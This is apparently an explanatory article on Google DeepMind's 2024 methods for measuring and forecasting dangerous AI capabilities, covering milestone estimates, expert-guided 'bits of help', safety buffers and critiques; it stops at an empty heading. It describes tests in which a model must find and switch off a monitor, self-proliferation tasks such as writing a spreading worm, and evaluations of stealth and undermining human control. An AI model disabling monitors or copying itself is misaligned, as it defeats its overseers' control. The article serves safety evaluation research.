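# Mary Phuong's 2024 methods for measuring and forecasting dangerous AI capabilities

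## Why measure a dangerous capability before a model has it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping an amateur prepare a biological attack. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all built safety plans around such tests, so the results affect how closely a company guards a model and who gets to use it. Most of the tests give only a yes or no result. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to use them to estimate how far a failing model is from succeeding and when a later one might succeed.

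Mary Phuong, a research scientist at the company, led that work. According to her profile page at MATS, a research mentoring programme, she has since moved to the related problem of how to stop models that the company runs internally from causing severe harm or committing sabotage, even if they were inclined to.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong and 26 co-authors, describes a programme of tests in four areas: persuasion and deception, cyber-security, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. The team tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models in January 2024, a month after their release. Phuong gave examples of each kind of test in a July 2024 talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*. In the persuasion tests, a model chats with a volunteer and tries to win their trust or talk them into something against their own interest. In the cyber-security tests, it attempts "Capture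 the Flag" puzzles, toy hacking problems that people normally solve for fun or training. Self-proliferation means that an AI keeps itself running without human help, so the tasks include setting up an email account and a Bitcoin address. Self-reasoning is an AI's ability to work out facts about its own situation. In one test, the model must write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocks all swearing, and it succeeds only if it notices the monitor and switches it off. Many of the tasks need an agent, which is a language model wrapped in software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running code or browsing. The team found no strong dangerous capabilities in the Gemini 1.0 models but flagged early warning signs.

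### What a failed test hides

Suppose, for simplicity, that a hacking task has ten steps and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one. At 30% per step, its end-to-end success rate (the share of complete, unaided attempts that succeed) is about six in a million. At 60% per step, it is about six in a thousand. An evaluator who runs ten attempts with each model will very likely record zero successes for both. But if the second model improves by another 30 percentage points, to 90% per step, it will complete the whole task about a third of the time.

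Two models can both correctly score zero on a task even if one of them is a single upgrade away from success, and the evaluator can't tell which one from the scores. A developer who waits for the first pass may find that the model already succeeds often. Phuong therefore wanted a fairly continuous measure that her team could plot over time. Her candidates included the subtasks a model can complete and the amount of human help it needs to finish.

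### The timing argument

According to the talk, DeepMind first identifies what it calls a "critical capability level" for each threat, at which a model could cause severe harm unless safety measures are in place. The tests should trigger some time before a model reaches that level. When they do, the company either secures the model against theft or restricts what users can do with it. If a model has not triggered the tests, somebody has to estimate how long it will be until one does. Phuong called this the "time to trigger" and thought very little work was going into estimating it.

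The talk assumes that work on safety measures has to start early. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's plan for handling severe risks, first published in May 2024, helps show why. Its security measures range from multi-factor authentication to tamper-resistant workstations and dedicated hardware on which people generally cannot get at the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. For the strictest control over users' access to a dangerous capability, the company wrote that the technical options were still an open research problem. It seems unlikely that anyone could put all of this in place between a worrying test result and a product launch.

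Phuong had two reservations about her own tests. She said their link to the real threats was very rough, and that they were "definitely not at the threshold" where drastic action would be justified. The hacking suite, for instance, lacked very difficult challenges. An early-warning evaluation has to be easier than the real task, because a model is meant to pass it some time before reaching a critical capability level, so the second reservation is less damaging than it sounds. But nobody knew how much easier these tests were, so a pass would show that a model had improved without showing how much time remained. Phuong doubted that such a result would persuade anyone to act.

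She had some evidence that the time could be short. Gemini 1.5 Pro came only two or three months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, yet it scored 20% higher on most of the tests and 10% higher on some of the persuasion measures. Her team then tried elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or training to get the best performance from a model, and gained roughly another 30% within a few weeks. These are round figures from a short talk and cover only one pair of models. She also didn't say whether they were percentage points or relative gains, so they aren't enough to estimate a growth rate. But they show that a few weeks of work by the testers could matter about as much as the step from one model to the next.

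Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report a more extreme case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common class of memory error. When a different team put better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A low score may therefore reflect the evaluator's effort as much as the model's limits, so any estimate of the time left before a model has a dangerous capability must allow for outsiders who try harder.

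### How the argument became company policy

DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework turned the timing argument into a procedure, and its acknowledgements list Phuong among the contributors. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) cited her team's paper as a source of mechanisms for a future "early warning system", including ways to assess how close a model is to succeeding at a task it currently fails.

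In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute combines model size, data, computing power and algorithmic progress into one figure. The company would choose early-warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before getting within one of these intervals of a critical level. This safety buffer is the time or growth in capability left between the warning and the critical level.

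Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests must trigger a warning by 100 units. A model that triggers no warning at 99 units is tested again at 594, just below the dangerous level. If the tests work as intended, this buffer makes it safe to keep scaling the model until the next round. But in this example the company gets its warning with only 1% of growth left, which may be too late to build safety measures it doesn't already have.

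Under the 2024 framework, if a model reached the warning thresholds before the safety measures were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests. To avoid a pause, a developer needs to anticipate when a model will reach those thresholds, and Phuong's time to trigger serves this purpose. The framework's plans for future work included forecasting when models would reach critical levels.

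In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make the argument more generally for DeepMind. They say developers face an "evidence dilemma" because they have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence that the capabilities behind them exist. They propose tying each danger threshold to a measurable test score and scheduling work on safety measures according to forecasts of when models will reach it. They acknowledge that this assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities can grow in calendar time. If AI systems begin to accelerate AI research, a sixfold buffer that once took many months to use up could be gone in weeks.

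Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the buffer but drops the fixed schedule. It came out on 17 April and was still the newest version in late September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*. Instead of testing at every sixfold increase, the company now assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside Google, and reassesses later versions if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier safety reasoning. "Alert thresholds" set slightly below the critical levels are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. They can be based on expert judgment as well as test scores. If progress looks too fast for the buffer, the company may test more often or move the thresholds.

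Version 3.1 also adds a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's abilities to get around basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own deployment. The test with the blocked swear word was an early, crude probe of these abilities, and Phuong has also worked on evaluations of both.

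Under the new version, Google DeepMind may move an alert threshold after a model crosses it, if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant. This is sensible when the tests are as easy as the ones Phuong described, because models will pass some of them long before they are dangerous. But it also allows the company to change what counts as a warning after a model has triggered one.

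### Will the warning come first?

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, doubt that early warning can be relied on this heavily. *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out what must be true for it to work. The warning abilities must be necessary for the dangerous ones, or a model could acquire the dangerous ones without them. The gap between acquiring the two must also be longer than the interval between tests. And the forecasts must be accurate, which normally takes a track record. Nobody had one, and there may be few generations of models in which to build one before dangerous models arrive.

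In their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways the scheme could fail. The warning ability may appear so soon before the dangerous one that a model gains both between one test and the next. Or a third factor, such as a better elicitation method, may unlock both at once. More frequent testing would help with the first failure but not the second.

The objection is strongest when the ability used as a warning sign is only related to the dangerous one, as when a developer uses scores on toy hacking puzzles to judge how well a model would attack a real network. It is weaker when the test measures progress on the dangerous task itself. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities emerge in a predictable order, and that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Similarly, a model that must complete ten steps will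 not finish the task while it is stuck on the fourth, unless it finds a route that the evaluators overlooked. Barnett and Thiergart emphasize this exception most for AI systems acting on their own, which may approach a task in ways no human would.

DeepMind's researchers appeal to continuity, the idea that capabilities improve gradually from one model to the next. Rohin Shah, who heads alignment and safety there for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work), said in an interview with Rob Wiblin that he thought an unexpectedly large jump between models was pretty unlikely. The record of general capabilities gives him some support, but smooth general progress doesn't guarantee smooth progress on a particular dangerous task. In the ten-step example, the success rate per step could climb steadily from 60% to 90% while the success rate for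 the whole task rose from almost zero to about a third. Continuity is therefore a better argument for measuring partial progress, as Phuong wanted, than for relying on pass rates.

### What happens after a warning?

A warning is also of little use if nobody has to act on it. Under the 2024 framework, the company would "formulate a response plan" when a model passed the early-warning tests. Phuong told an audience in July that DeepMind had "committed" to put safety measures in place once the tests triggered. But in their October summary of the DeepMind team's work, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) conceded that the framework contained no commitments. One reader of the summary objected that formulating a response plan amounted to taking some unspecified action, and that a company trying to build AGI within years ought to be able to state exactly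 what would make it stop.

Their defence was that the science was young, best practice would change, and what mattered was whether the work got done. They pointed out that DeepMind had run and reported its tests on Gemini 1.5, and they thought these were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. That is a fair answer to anyone who suspected the company of not testing, but it doesn't really address the reader's point about what happens when a model passes, because a result that rules out extreme risk doesn't test a response plan.

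Shah went further in the interview, stressing that he was speaking only for himself. He thinks firm commitments are a mistake in themselves, because researchers change their minds. A few years ago, he said, people in the field liked the idea of adding alignment research to models' training data, but now most would rather filter it out. He also thinks such commitments aren't binding, since a company can rewrite one it wants to get out of. He would like to see outside auditors with enough access and time to judge what companies actually do.

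That last suggestion addresses a gap that remains. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new tracked levels but found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Even so, on 30 September 2026 Google said that it would keep Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to safety. The episode shows that the company will restrict a release without a binding rule. It is weaker evidence about early warning, because a developer can also withhold a finished model after finding the danger late.

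Shah also objected to requiring companies to complete tests before each release. Launch schedules are tight, he argued, so such a rule pushes evaluators towards tests that are quick instead of good. He would make an exception for tests of a model's inclinations, because small changes in training can alter those from one model to the next. For abilities, he thinks a result from the previous model, or from a month ago, is good enough, provided there is a reasonable buffer between the point where the tests trigger and the point of real danger. Version 3.1 is stricter. It requires an assessment before a new frontier model's first release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Shah's proposal also relies more on the buffer than the rule it would replace. If the last test was run a month ago or on the previous model, the company needs good grounds for believing that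 the new model has not crossed the buffer, and a score of zero on the earlier test is very little evidence of that.

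## How can progress be measured on a task that a model still fails?

Phuong's team tried its method for measuring progress on the self-proliferation tasks, in which an agent can make a lot of progress and still fail. Phuong described two tasks in her talk that are more ambitious than the simple email and Bitcoin ones: building a product that people would pay for, and editing a podcast so that a celebrity seems to ask for donations. Other tasks test skills that an AI would need to improve itself, such as implementing a research paper from scratch.

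Ten of the tasks are public as part of *Inspect Evals*, an open collection of language model tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute created with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The ten don't include "Worm", in which an agent must write a program that spreads to undefended machines on the same network. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes both "Worm" and a public task, "Install model", from the DeepMind paper. "Install model" requires the agent to install Mistral 7B, a small open model, on a rented cloud machine and get it to answer a simple question.

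*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its 1.0 models, states only that agents were not close to succeeding on most of the self-proliferation tests. The 2024 paper offers four ways to measure how far agents are from succeeding. When one method gave no estimate, the team moved on to the next.

### Running the whole task

The obvious way to measure an agent's success rate is to run the complete task several times and divide the successes by the trials. This works well for an agent that succeeds a third of the time. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain that it is impractical when successes are rare, because the average number of runs needed to see one success is one divided by the success rate. For an agent that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, that average is 100,000 runs. If each run took two hours, 100,000 runs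 would take about 23 years of running time, with a 37% chance of seeing no success.

Most evaluators can't do 100,000 runs, even in parallel, because the public version of the tasks requires a person to approve every step by default. Approval is required because the agents have access to the live web, where they might send spam or download something malicious.

### Dividing the task into milestones

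If no complete run succeeds, the evaluators use milestones, the ordered subtasks that make up the task. The milestones in the Bitcoin wallet task are downloading the wallet software, creating a wallet and generating an address. The evaluators start the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, so they can test whether it can create a wallet even if it never manages to download the software. Each starting point comes from a golden solution, a human-written demonstration of how to complete the task. The evaluators ran the agent ten times from each starting point.

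The estimate for the whole task is the product of these conditional success rates:

P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 1 and 2)

If an agent downloads the software in eight runs out of ten, creates the wallet in five and generates the address in two, its estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%. The separate rates also show where the agent gets stuck, which may not be clear from failed attempts at the whole task.

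Testing milestones separately makes better use of the same number of trials. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a 10% success rate, so the whole task succeeds 1% of the time. In 100 complete runs, about 90 fail at the first milestone and so provide no data on the second, and there is a 37% chance that all 100 fail. If the evaluator instead runs each milestone 100 times, both measured rates should be fairly near 10%. Their product estimates the success rate of the whole task, with about a fifth of the variance of the estimate from complete runs. Højmark and colleagues proved that splitting a task this way never increases the variance, as long as the milestones are necessary steps in a fixed order. They also found that the method tends to underestimate the success rate when an agent can reach the goal by another route.

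### How much do ten failures prove?

If the agent fails all ten runs at some milestone, the product of the milestone success rates is zero. That is not a useful estimate, because ten failures don't show that success is impossible. Phuong's team therefore used a Bayesian calculation to put an upper bound on the success rate.

The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely before the test. After ten failures in ten attempts, the mean estimate of the success rate is 1/12, or about 8%. The 97.5th percentile is about 28%, so an agent that has failed a milestone ten times could easily have a true success rate of 10%.

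The bound is much tighter when a task has several milestones. "Implement paper" has four, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. The average estimate for the whole task is then 1/12 to the fourth power, or about 1 in 21,000. The DeepMind team reported a 97.5% bound below 1 in 2,700. Multiplying the four separate bounds of 28% would have given a looser bound of about 1 in 150, because it assumes that all four success rates are at the top of their ranges at once, which is very unlikely.

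The milestone method reaches this bound with 40 runs, each covering only part of the task. An evaluator using complete runs and the same kind of prior would need about 10,000 failures in a row to reach the same bound. Most of this reduction comes from assuming that the four success rates are independent. Before any runs, four uniform priors already imply an average success rate of 1 in 16 for the whole task, and eight would imply 1 in 256. The bound therefore depends partly on how many parts the evaluators divide the task into.

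Independence can also fail because of a shared cause. For example, an agent might use its tools correctly in 10% of its runs, completing all four milestones, and get nothing right in the other 90%. Its success rate at each milestone is 10%, and multiplying the four rates gives 1 in 10,000, but its true success rate on the whole task is 10%.

The reported bound also covers only one complete attempt, whereas an agent in the real world could keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts the same forty failures could cover, using a confidence statement instead of the Bayesian prior. They wanted 97.5% confidence that the agent had at most a 1% chance of finishing, and they counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The forty failures support that claim for up to 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the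 agent keeps the milestones it has already passed.

The smaller figure looks more realistic for many of these tasks. Wallet software, for example, normally stays installed when an agent fails to generate an address, so the agent can retry the last step. Even the figure of 10 depends on the assumption, which the test can't check, that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points.

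An upper bound also doesn't distinguish between two failing models. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra have the same record on "Implement paper", so they get the same bound even if one came much closer to passing.

### Letting an expert choose

When an agent failed a milestone in all ten runs, Phuong's team used expert best-of-N. At each step, the agent proposes N possible actions instead of one. The instructions in UK AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* set N to 16, as in the original paper. The software ranks the proposals by the probability the model assigned to each. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first that seems to make progress, and the agent carries it out.

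The expert contributes only choices, so every action still comes from the model. This can bring out rare behaviour that ten ordinary runs would miss. It also provides a measure of help, because an agent that needs the expert to reach far down the list is presumably further from succeeding alone. If the chosen action is ranked i, the agent's score increases by

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Specifying the top-ranked action takes 1 bit, the second 2.58, the third 3.58 and the sixteenth 8.09.

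The formula comes from a standard result in information theory. Communicating a choice takes –log₂(p) bits if the choice was assigned probability p in advance. The probability assigned to rank i is 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first rank, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Each weight equals 1/i – 1/(i + 1), so the intermediate terms cancel in the sum and the total approaches one. The weights can therefore act as a prior over ranks, meaning a guess, made before seeing the list, about where the first useful action will be. The first 16 ranks have 94% of the total weight.

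The team could have used other priors that add up to one. Equal weights on 16 actions would assign 4 bits to each action and give the agent no credit for ranking a good action first. Weights that halve at every rank would assign 16 bits to the sixteenth action, about twice as many as the team's formula does. Højmark and colleagues consider the team's prior reasonable because it falls with rank but spreads the weight more evenly than halving does. However, nobody derived the prior from how often models succeed.

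Suppose an agent is stuck on generating a Bitcoin address, and the expert gets it through in four steps by taking the actions ranked 1, 3, 1 and 2. The expert's help amounts to 1 + 3.58 + 1 + 2.58, or about 8.2 bits. The implied probability of success without help is 2 to the power of minus the number of bits, or about 1/288. Multiplying the weights of the four actions gives the same result, since 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/288.

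Now suppose the next model needs the actions ranked 1, 1, 1 and 2. Its bit score is about 5.6, and its implied probability of success is 1 in 48. If those probabilities were accurate, ten unguided runs would most likely produce no successes for either model, but the bit score would clearly improve.

In this example, the score rises by one bit even when the expert only approves the agent's first choice, so a long, easy task can require more bits than a short, difficult one. The score seems safer for comparing two models on the same task than for comparing different tasks or estimating the literal chance of success.

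### Measuring against a human demonstration

Expert best-of-N gives no finite score if none of the proposed actions makes progress. Phuong's last resort was to calculate the probability that the model would have produced the golden solution, a human demonstration of the task. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The evaluators give the model the demonstration with its context, such as the output of any commands, and multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the human's actions.

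This method always gives a probability above zero unless the model rules out a token completely. But it measures the probability of only one exact way of completing the task, so it gives a lower bound that can be far below the agent's real chance of success. If a demonstration contains 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the total negative log-probability is 100 bits, or roughly one chance in 10³⁰. The same agent might have a decent chance of completing the task with slightly different commands or differently worded notes.

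The demonstration also needs to stay secret, because a model that has seen it in training will assign it a high probability without necessarily having become better at the task. UK AISI keeps the solutions in an encrypted file so that they don't end up in training data collected from the web. The password is in the public instructions, so the encryption protects against little besides automated scraping.

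### A number to plot across models

The results of these methods fit on one scale because a probability can be converted into bits and back. For example, a milestone that an agent passes in a quarter of its runs corresponds to 2 bits. Phuong said that combining the milestones, the expert's choices and the human demonstrations gives the number of bits of assistance an AI needs to solve the task. She hoped to plot this number for successive models.

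*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of smaller open models, has such a score for three models, based on ten self-proliferation tasks and their 45 milestones:

| Model | Tasks completed end to end | Tasks with success on every milestone | Milestones passed | Bits of expert help to solve all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 (36%) | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 12,462 |
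| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11,046 |

All three models have an end-to-end score of zero. Gemma 2 27B, the largest of the Gemma 2 models, couldn't complete even the Bitcoin wallet task, which Google's researchers considered the easiest. The other columns do show differences between the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone of two tasks when it started from prepared positions, but it never completed either task from start to finish. The share of milestones passed rose by 20 percentage points between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fits the 20% figure in Phuong's talk, at least for this group of tests.

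The two measures of partial progress rank the models in the same order but give different distances between them. Gemma 2 27B was two thirds of the way from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro when measured by milestones, but less than a third of the way when measured in bits. A forecaster using these scores would have to choose between the measures, and the choice could greatly change the predicted date.

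The bit totals are also surprisingly large. An expert's choice among 16 actions adds at most 8.09 bits, so reaching 11,046 would take more than 1,300 choices, all from the bottom of the list. Much of the total probably comes from golden solutions, where long strings of tokens can add hundreds of bits. If so, the least accurate of the four methods dominates the score, and an improvement on the easier tasks would barely change it.

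Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 1,980 fewer bits than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. As a rough forecast, five or six more steps of that size would bring the total to zero, which would take a year to a year and a half if each step took two or three months. But two models are too few to tell whether the trend is linear. The total also combines ten very different tasks, so a model could pass several of them while still needing thousands of bits for the others. Separate plots for each task would be more useful for estimating when a particular test will trigger.

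Google seems not to have published a score in bits since. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) includes no self-proliferation score. Google's researchers explained in it that they had chosen a "streamlined" set of evaluations because thoroughly testing a more capable model often provides enough assurance about weaker ones. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues still recommended milestones to capture gradual improvement.

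By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), self-proliferation was no longer a main area of Google's tests for severe risks. The four main areas were weapons of mass destruction, cyber-security, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment, which covers a model's ability to undermine human control. The team ran each hacking challenge up to 50 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The two easier sets of challenges from 2024 had become too easy and the hardest was still too difficult, so they gave little information about progress. The researchers added a set of 48 challenges at three levels of difficulty, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved half of the 12 hardest. The model also crossed the company's early-warning threshold for cyber-attacks.

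A better range of task difficulty can provide some of what Phuong wanted from partial scores, without needing an expert to choose actions. It helps less when a model fails nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no successes in 50 trials each on eight of the 11 situational-awareness challenges. With a uniform prior, the 97.5% upper bound on each success rate is about 7%, but these results can't distinguish one failing model from another.

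Outsiders can run the self-proliferation tasks on newer models with UK AISI's version, which supports complete runs, milestones and expert best-of-N. The work is slow because some tasks need rented cloud machines and access keys, and guided runs need an expert who can judge up to 16 proposals at every step. The public version also has no separate mode for scoring golden solutions. Outsiders can still compare new models with one another, but they can't directly compare their results with the three scores in *Gemma 2* if golden solutions make up much of Google's totals.

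## Do the estimates match how often models succeed?

Checking an estimate of one success in 100,000 directly would take too many runs, so Højmark and colleagues tried Phuong's methods on ten easier tasks, where they could run the agent and count its successes. The tasks involve running Python code, using a terminal and solving puzzles. In one, the agent calculates how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. In the simplest, it submits the number 1, then repeatedly doubles it and submits the result, through eight milestones. The team chose tasks whose steps depend heavily on one another, which should favour the milestone method.

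OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo the other four. For each task, the agent made 100 complete attempts and 100 attempts at each milestone. Højmark's team started each later milestone from a random successful attempt at the previous one, whereas DeepMind's team had started from a human demonstration. Højmark's team also did three guided runs per task, in which a human expert chose among 16 proposals at every step.

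The team graded the complete attempts in two ways. Under strict grading, an attempt succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. Under looser grading, only the final answer had to be right.

| Task | All milestones in order | Correct final answer | Milestone estimate (97.5% upper bound) | Estimate from expert help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling numbers | 96% | 96% | 95.2% (96.6%) | 0.4% |
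| Food sales | 73% | 95% | 76.9% (84.4%) | 5.5% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 91% | 55.6% (64.9%) | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 79% | 39.2% (47.7%) | 0.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 66.6% (75.3%) | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 38% | 48% | 31.7% (39.8%) | 1.7% |
| Debugging | 30% | 40% | 36.4% (45.2%) | 5.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 27% | 29% | 24.8% (32.8%) | 1.7% |
| Marathon pace | 20% | 25% | 17.6% (23.2%) | under 0.1% |
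| Agent script | 1% | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |

Under strict grading, nine of the ten measured rates fell within the 97.5% interval around the milestone estimate. When only the final answer counted, seven fell outside the interval, all above it.

Some of these misses are small. The Collatz rate is less than one percentage point above its upper bound and the marathon rate less than two, while a rate measured in 100 runs has a standard error of about four points. But the agent solved the freon task 91% of the time, against an estimate of 56% and an upper bound of 65%, which is too large a gap to be due to chance.

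### Other routes to the answer

On both the freon task and the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 100 attempts ended with the right answer even though the agent had missed a milestone or passed milestones out of order. The milestone method leaves out these attempts.

The team found several ways this can happen. In the marathon task, the model worked in marathons per hour instead of the kilometres per hour that the milestones assumed. One milestone had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps could still guess the right one. Models also sometimes gave the correct output of a long program without running it. One of DeepMind's own tasks, "Build product", has a similar problem. Its milestones put signing up for an online data service before installing some web software, but an agent could presumably do these in either order.

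The milestone method suits the Bitcoin wallet task much better, since it is hard to see how an agent could generate an address before creating a wallet. For a task like that, milestones save a lot of work. Højmark's team simulated a task with two milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, and found that the milestone estimate had 9.5 times less variance than an estimate from 100 complete runs. But lower variance means a narrower interval, so evaluators who overlook a route to success will be more confident in an estimate that is too low.

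The one estimate that failed even under strict grading was for the hardest task, "Agent script", in which the agent modifies a program, runs it and modifies it again. The estimate was 0.1%, and the measured rate was 1%. Only seven of 100 attempts had passed the first milestone, all with poor-quality work that the agent then had to build on. When the team started the second milestone from a human solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%. DeepMind's team always used human starting points, so its estimates could be too high as well as too low.

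### The price of an easy step

The estimates from expert help were much worse. All ten were below the final-answer rates, seven of them by a factor of more than ten. They also put tasks in the wrong order. "Agent script", which the agent solved 3% of the time, got a higher estimate than the doubling task, which it solved 96% of the time.

The cause is that every step counts as at least one bit. If the expert accepts the agent's first proposal at each of the doubling task's eight milestones, the total is 8 bits, which the formula converts to an estimated success rate of 1 in 256, or 0.4%. For a task with ten steps that the agent always gets right, the estimate would be 1 in 1,024.

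A different formula for converting bits into probabilities wouldn't fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that an easy task with enough trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", has as many bits as a hard task. Any formula would therefore give both tasks the same estimated success rate, even though their actual rates are very different.

They trace the error to importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. The evaluator draws samples from an altered process in which the event is common, then weights each sample by its probability under the original process divided by its probability under the altered one. Here the altered process is the agent with the expert choosing among its proposals. If nearly every proposal makes progress, the expert changes very little and the weight should be close to 1, but Phuong's formula never gives more than 1/2.

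The error is smaller on hard steps, where the agent gets stuck. If the proposals come in random order and only one in ten is useful, the correct weight for the step is 10%, and the formula gives about 8% when averaged over many guided runs. On trivial steps, the formula gives half the correct weight. Long tasks contain many trivial steps, and 20 of them are enough to make the estimate a million times too low.

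### Better estimators

Højmark's team had earlier tried a replacement called the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many of ten proposals make progress and then picks the best one. The evaluators treat the share of useful proposals as the step's success rate and combine the steps as they would milestones. A step where all ten proposals are useful barely lowers the estimate, and the estimate for the doubling task was 98%. Most of the ten estimates were fairly close to the strict success rates, but eight of the ten were still below the final-answer rates, and the freon estimate was only 24%.

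The new method has questionable assumptions of its own. It treats every proposal that the expert rejects as a dead end, although agents can recover from mistakes, and newer ones probably do so more often. It also assumes that later steps would have been equally hard after any of the useful proposals, although the expert followed only the best one. Ten proposals are also too few to estimate the probability of a useful action that the agent comes up with once in a thousand tries. In its September paper, the team recommends that evaluators borrow from the large literature on sampling rare events, and doesn't put this method forward.

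Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They trained an altered copy of a model to produce a rare event more often, sampled from the copy and weighted the results. Because the copy is also a language model, they could calculate its probabilities exactly, which nobody can do for a human expert's choices. In the settings that were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million.

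This improves on guessing a weight from a rank, but it is still far from a test of hacking or self-proliferation. The larger of the two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller one, GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for the rarest events stayed within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events. The weights also multiply with every token, so small discrepancies can grow very large over a long agent run. An evaluator needs access to the model's parameters and some signal of when the copy is getting closer to the event.

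### Does the score need to be a probability?

In her talk, Phuong presented bits of help as a "relatively continuous measure" to follow over time. The score can serve that purpose without being a correct probability, as long as it falls consistently as models improve at the same task. Højmark's test can't show whether it does, because only one model attempted each task.

The test was also unfair to expert best-of-N because it used mostly easy tasks. DeepMind's team used the method only on milestones that an agent had failed ten times, so they would never have used it on a task with a 96% success rate. Nine of Højmark's ten tasks had final-answer rates of 25% or more, while Phuong wanted to measure tasks on which success is almost impossible. Højmark's team chose easy tasks partly because they had limited computing power and needed accurate success rates to compare with.

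I expect the one-bit minimum per step to matter less when two models need about the same number of steps. But a better model may take extra steps to check its work, and each check would add a bit to its total.

A forecaster would have another problem when an agent starts to succeed on its own. If a milestone takes 20 steps, guided runs can never score below 20 bits, however good the agent becomes. Once the agent passes one of its ten unguided runs, the evaluators can use that success rate instead, and the score drops to about 3 bits. Someone extending the earlier trend would see a gradual decline and think success was far off, then see the score fall suddenly just as the agent began to succeed. Phuong wanted a continuous measure to avoid this kind of surprise.

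### Why low estimates are the dangerous ones

If an early-warning test overestimates a model's chance of success, the company prepares too soon, which costs money and may delay a product. If the test underestimates it, the company thinks its safety buffer is larger than it is. An upper bound should protect against underestimates, but in Højmark's test seven of ten measured rates were above the bound.

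Repeated attempts make the error worse. The bound for "Agent script" was 0.3%, which would give an agent a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. At the measured rate of 3%, the chance is 95%.

The same issue affects "Implement paper", where the forty failures cover 185 attempts by an agent that starts again after each failure, but only 10 by one that keeps its progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues attribute the difference to how the risk grows with the number of attempts. With four milestones, each with a small success rate p, the risk after B attempts is roughly Bp⁴ for the agent that starts again and (Bp)⁴/24 for the one that keeps its progress. Doubling the number of attempts therefore doubles the first risk and multiplies the second by 16.

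Even 10 attempts may be too generous. The calculation assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, but Højmark's agents did both. It also depends on the prepared starting points. Using a different one changed the estimate for "Agent script" from 0.1% to 4.3%.

### Other ways to measure dependence on help

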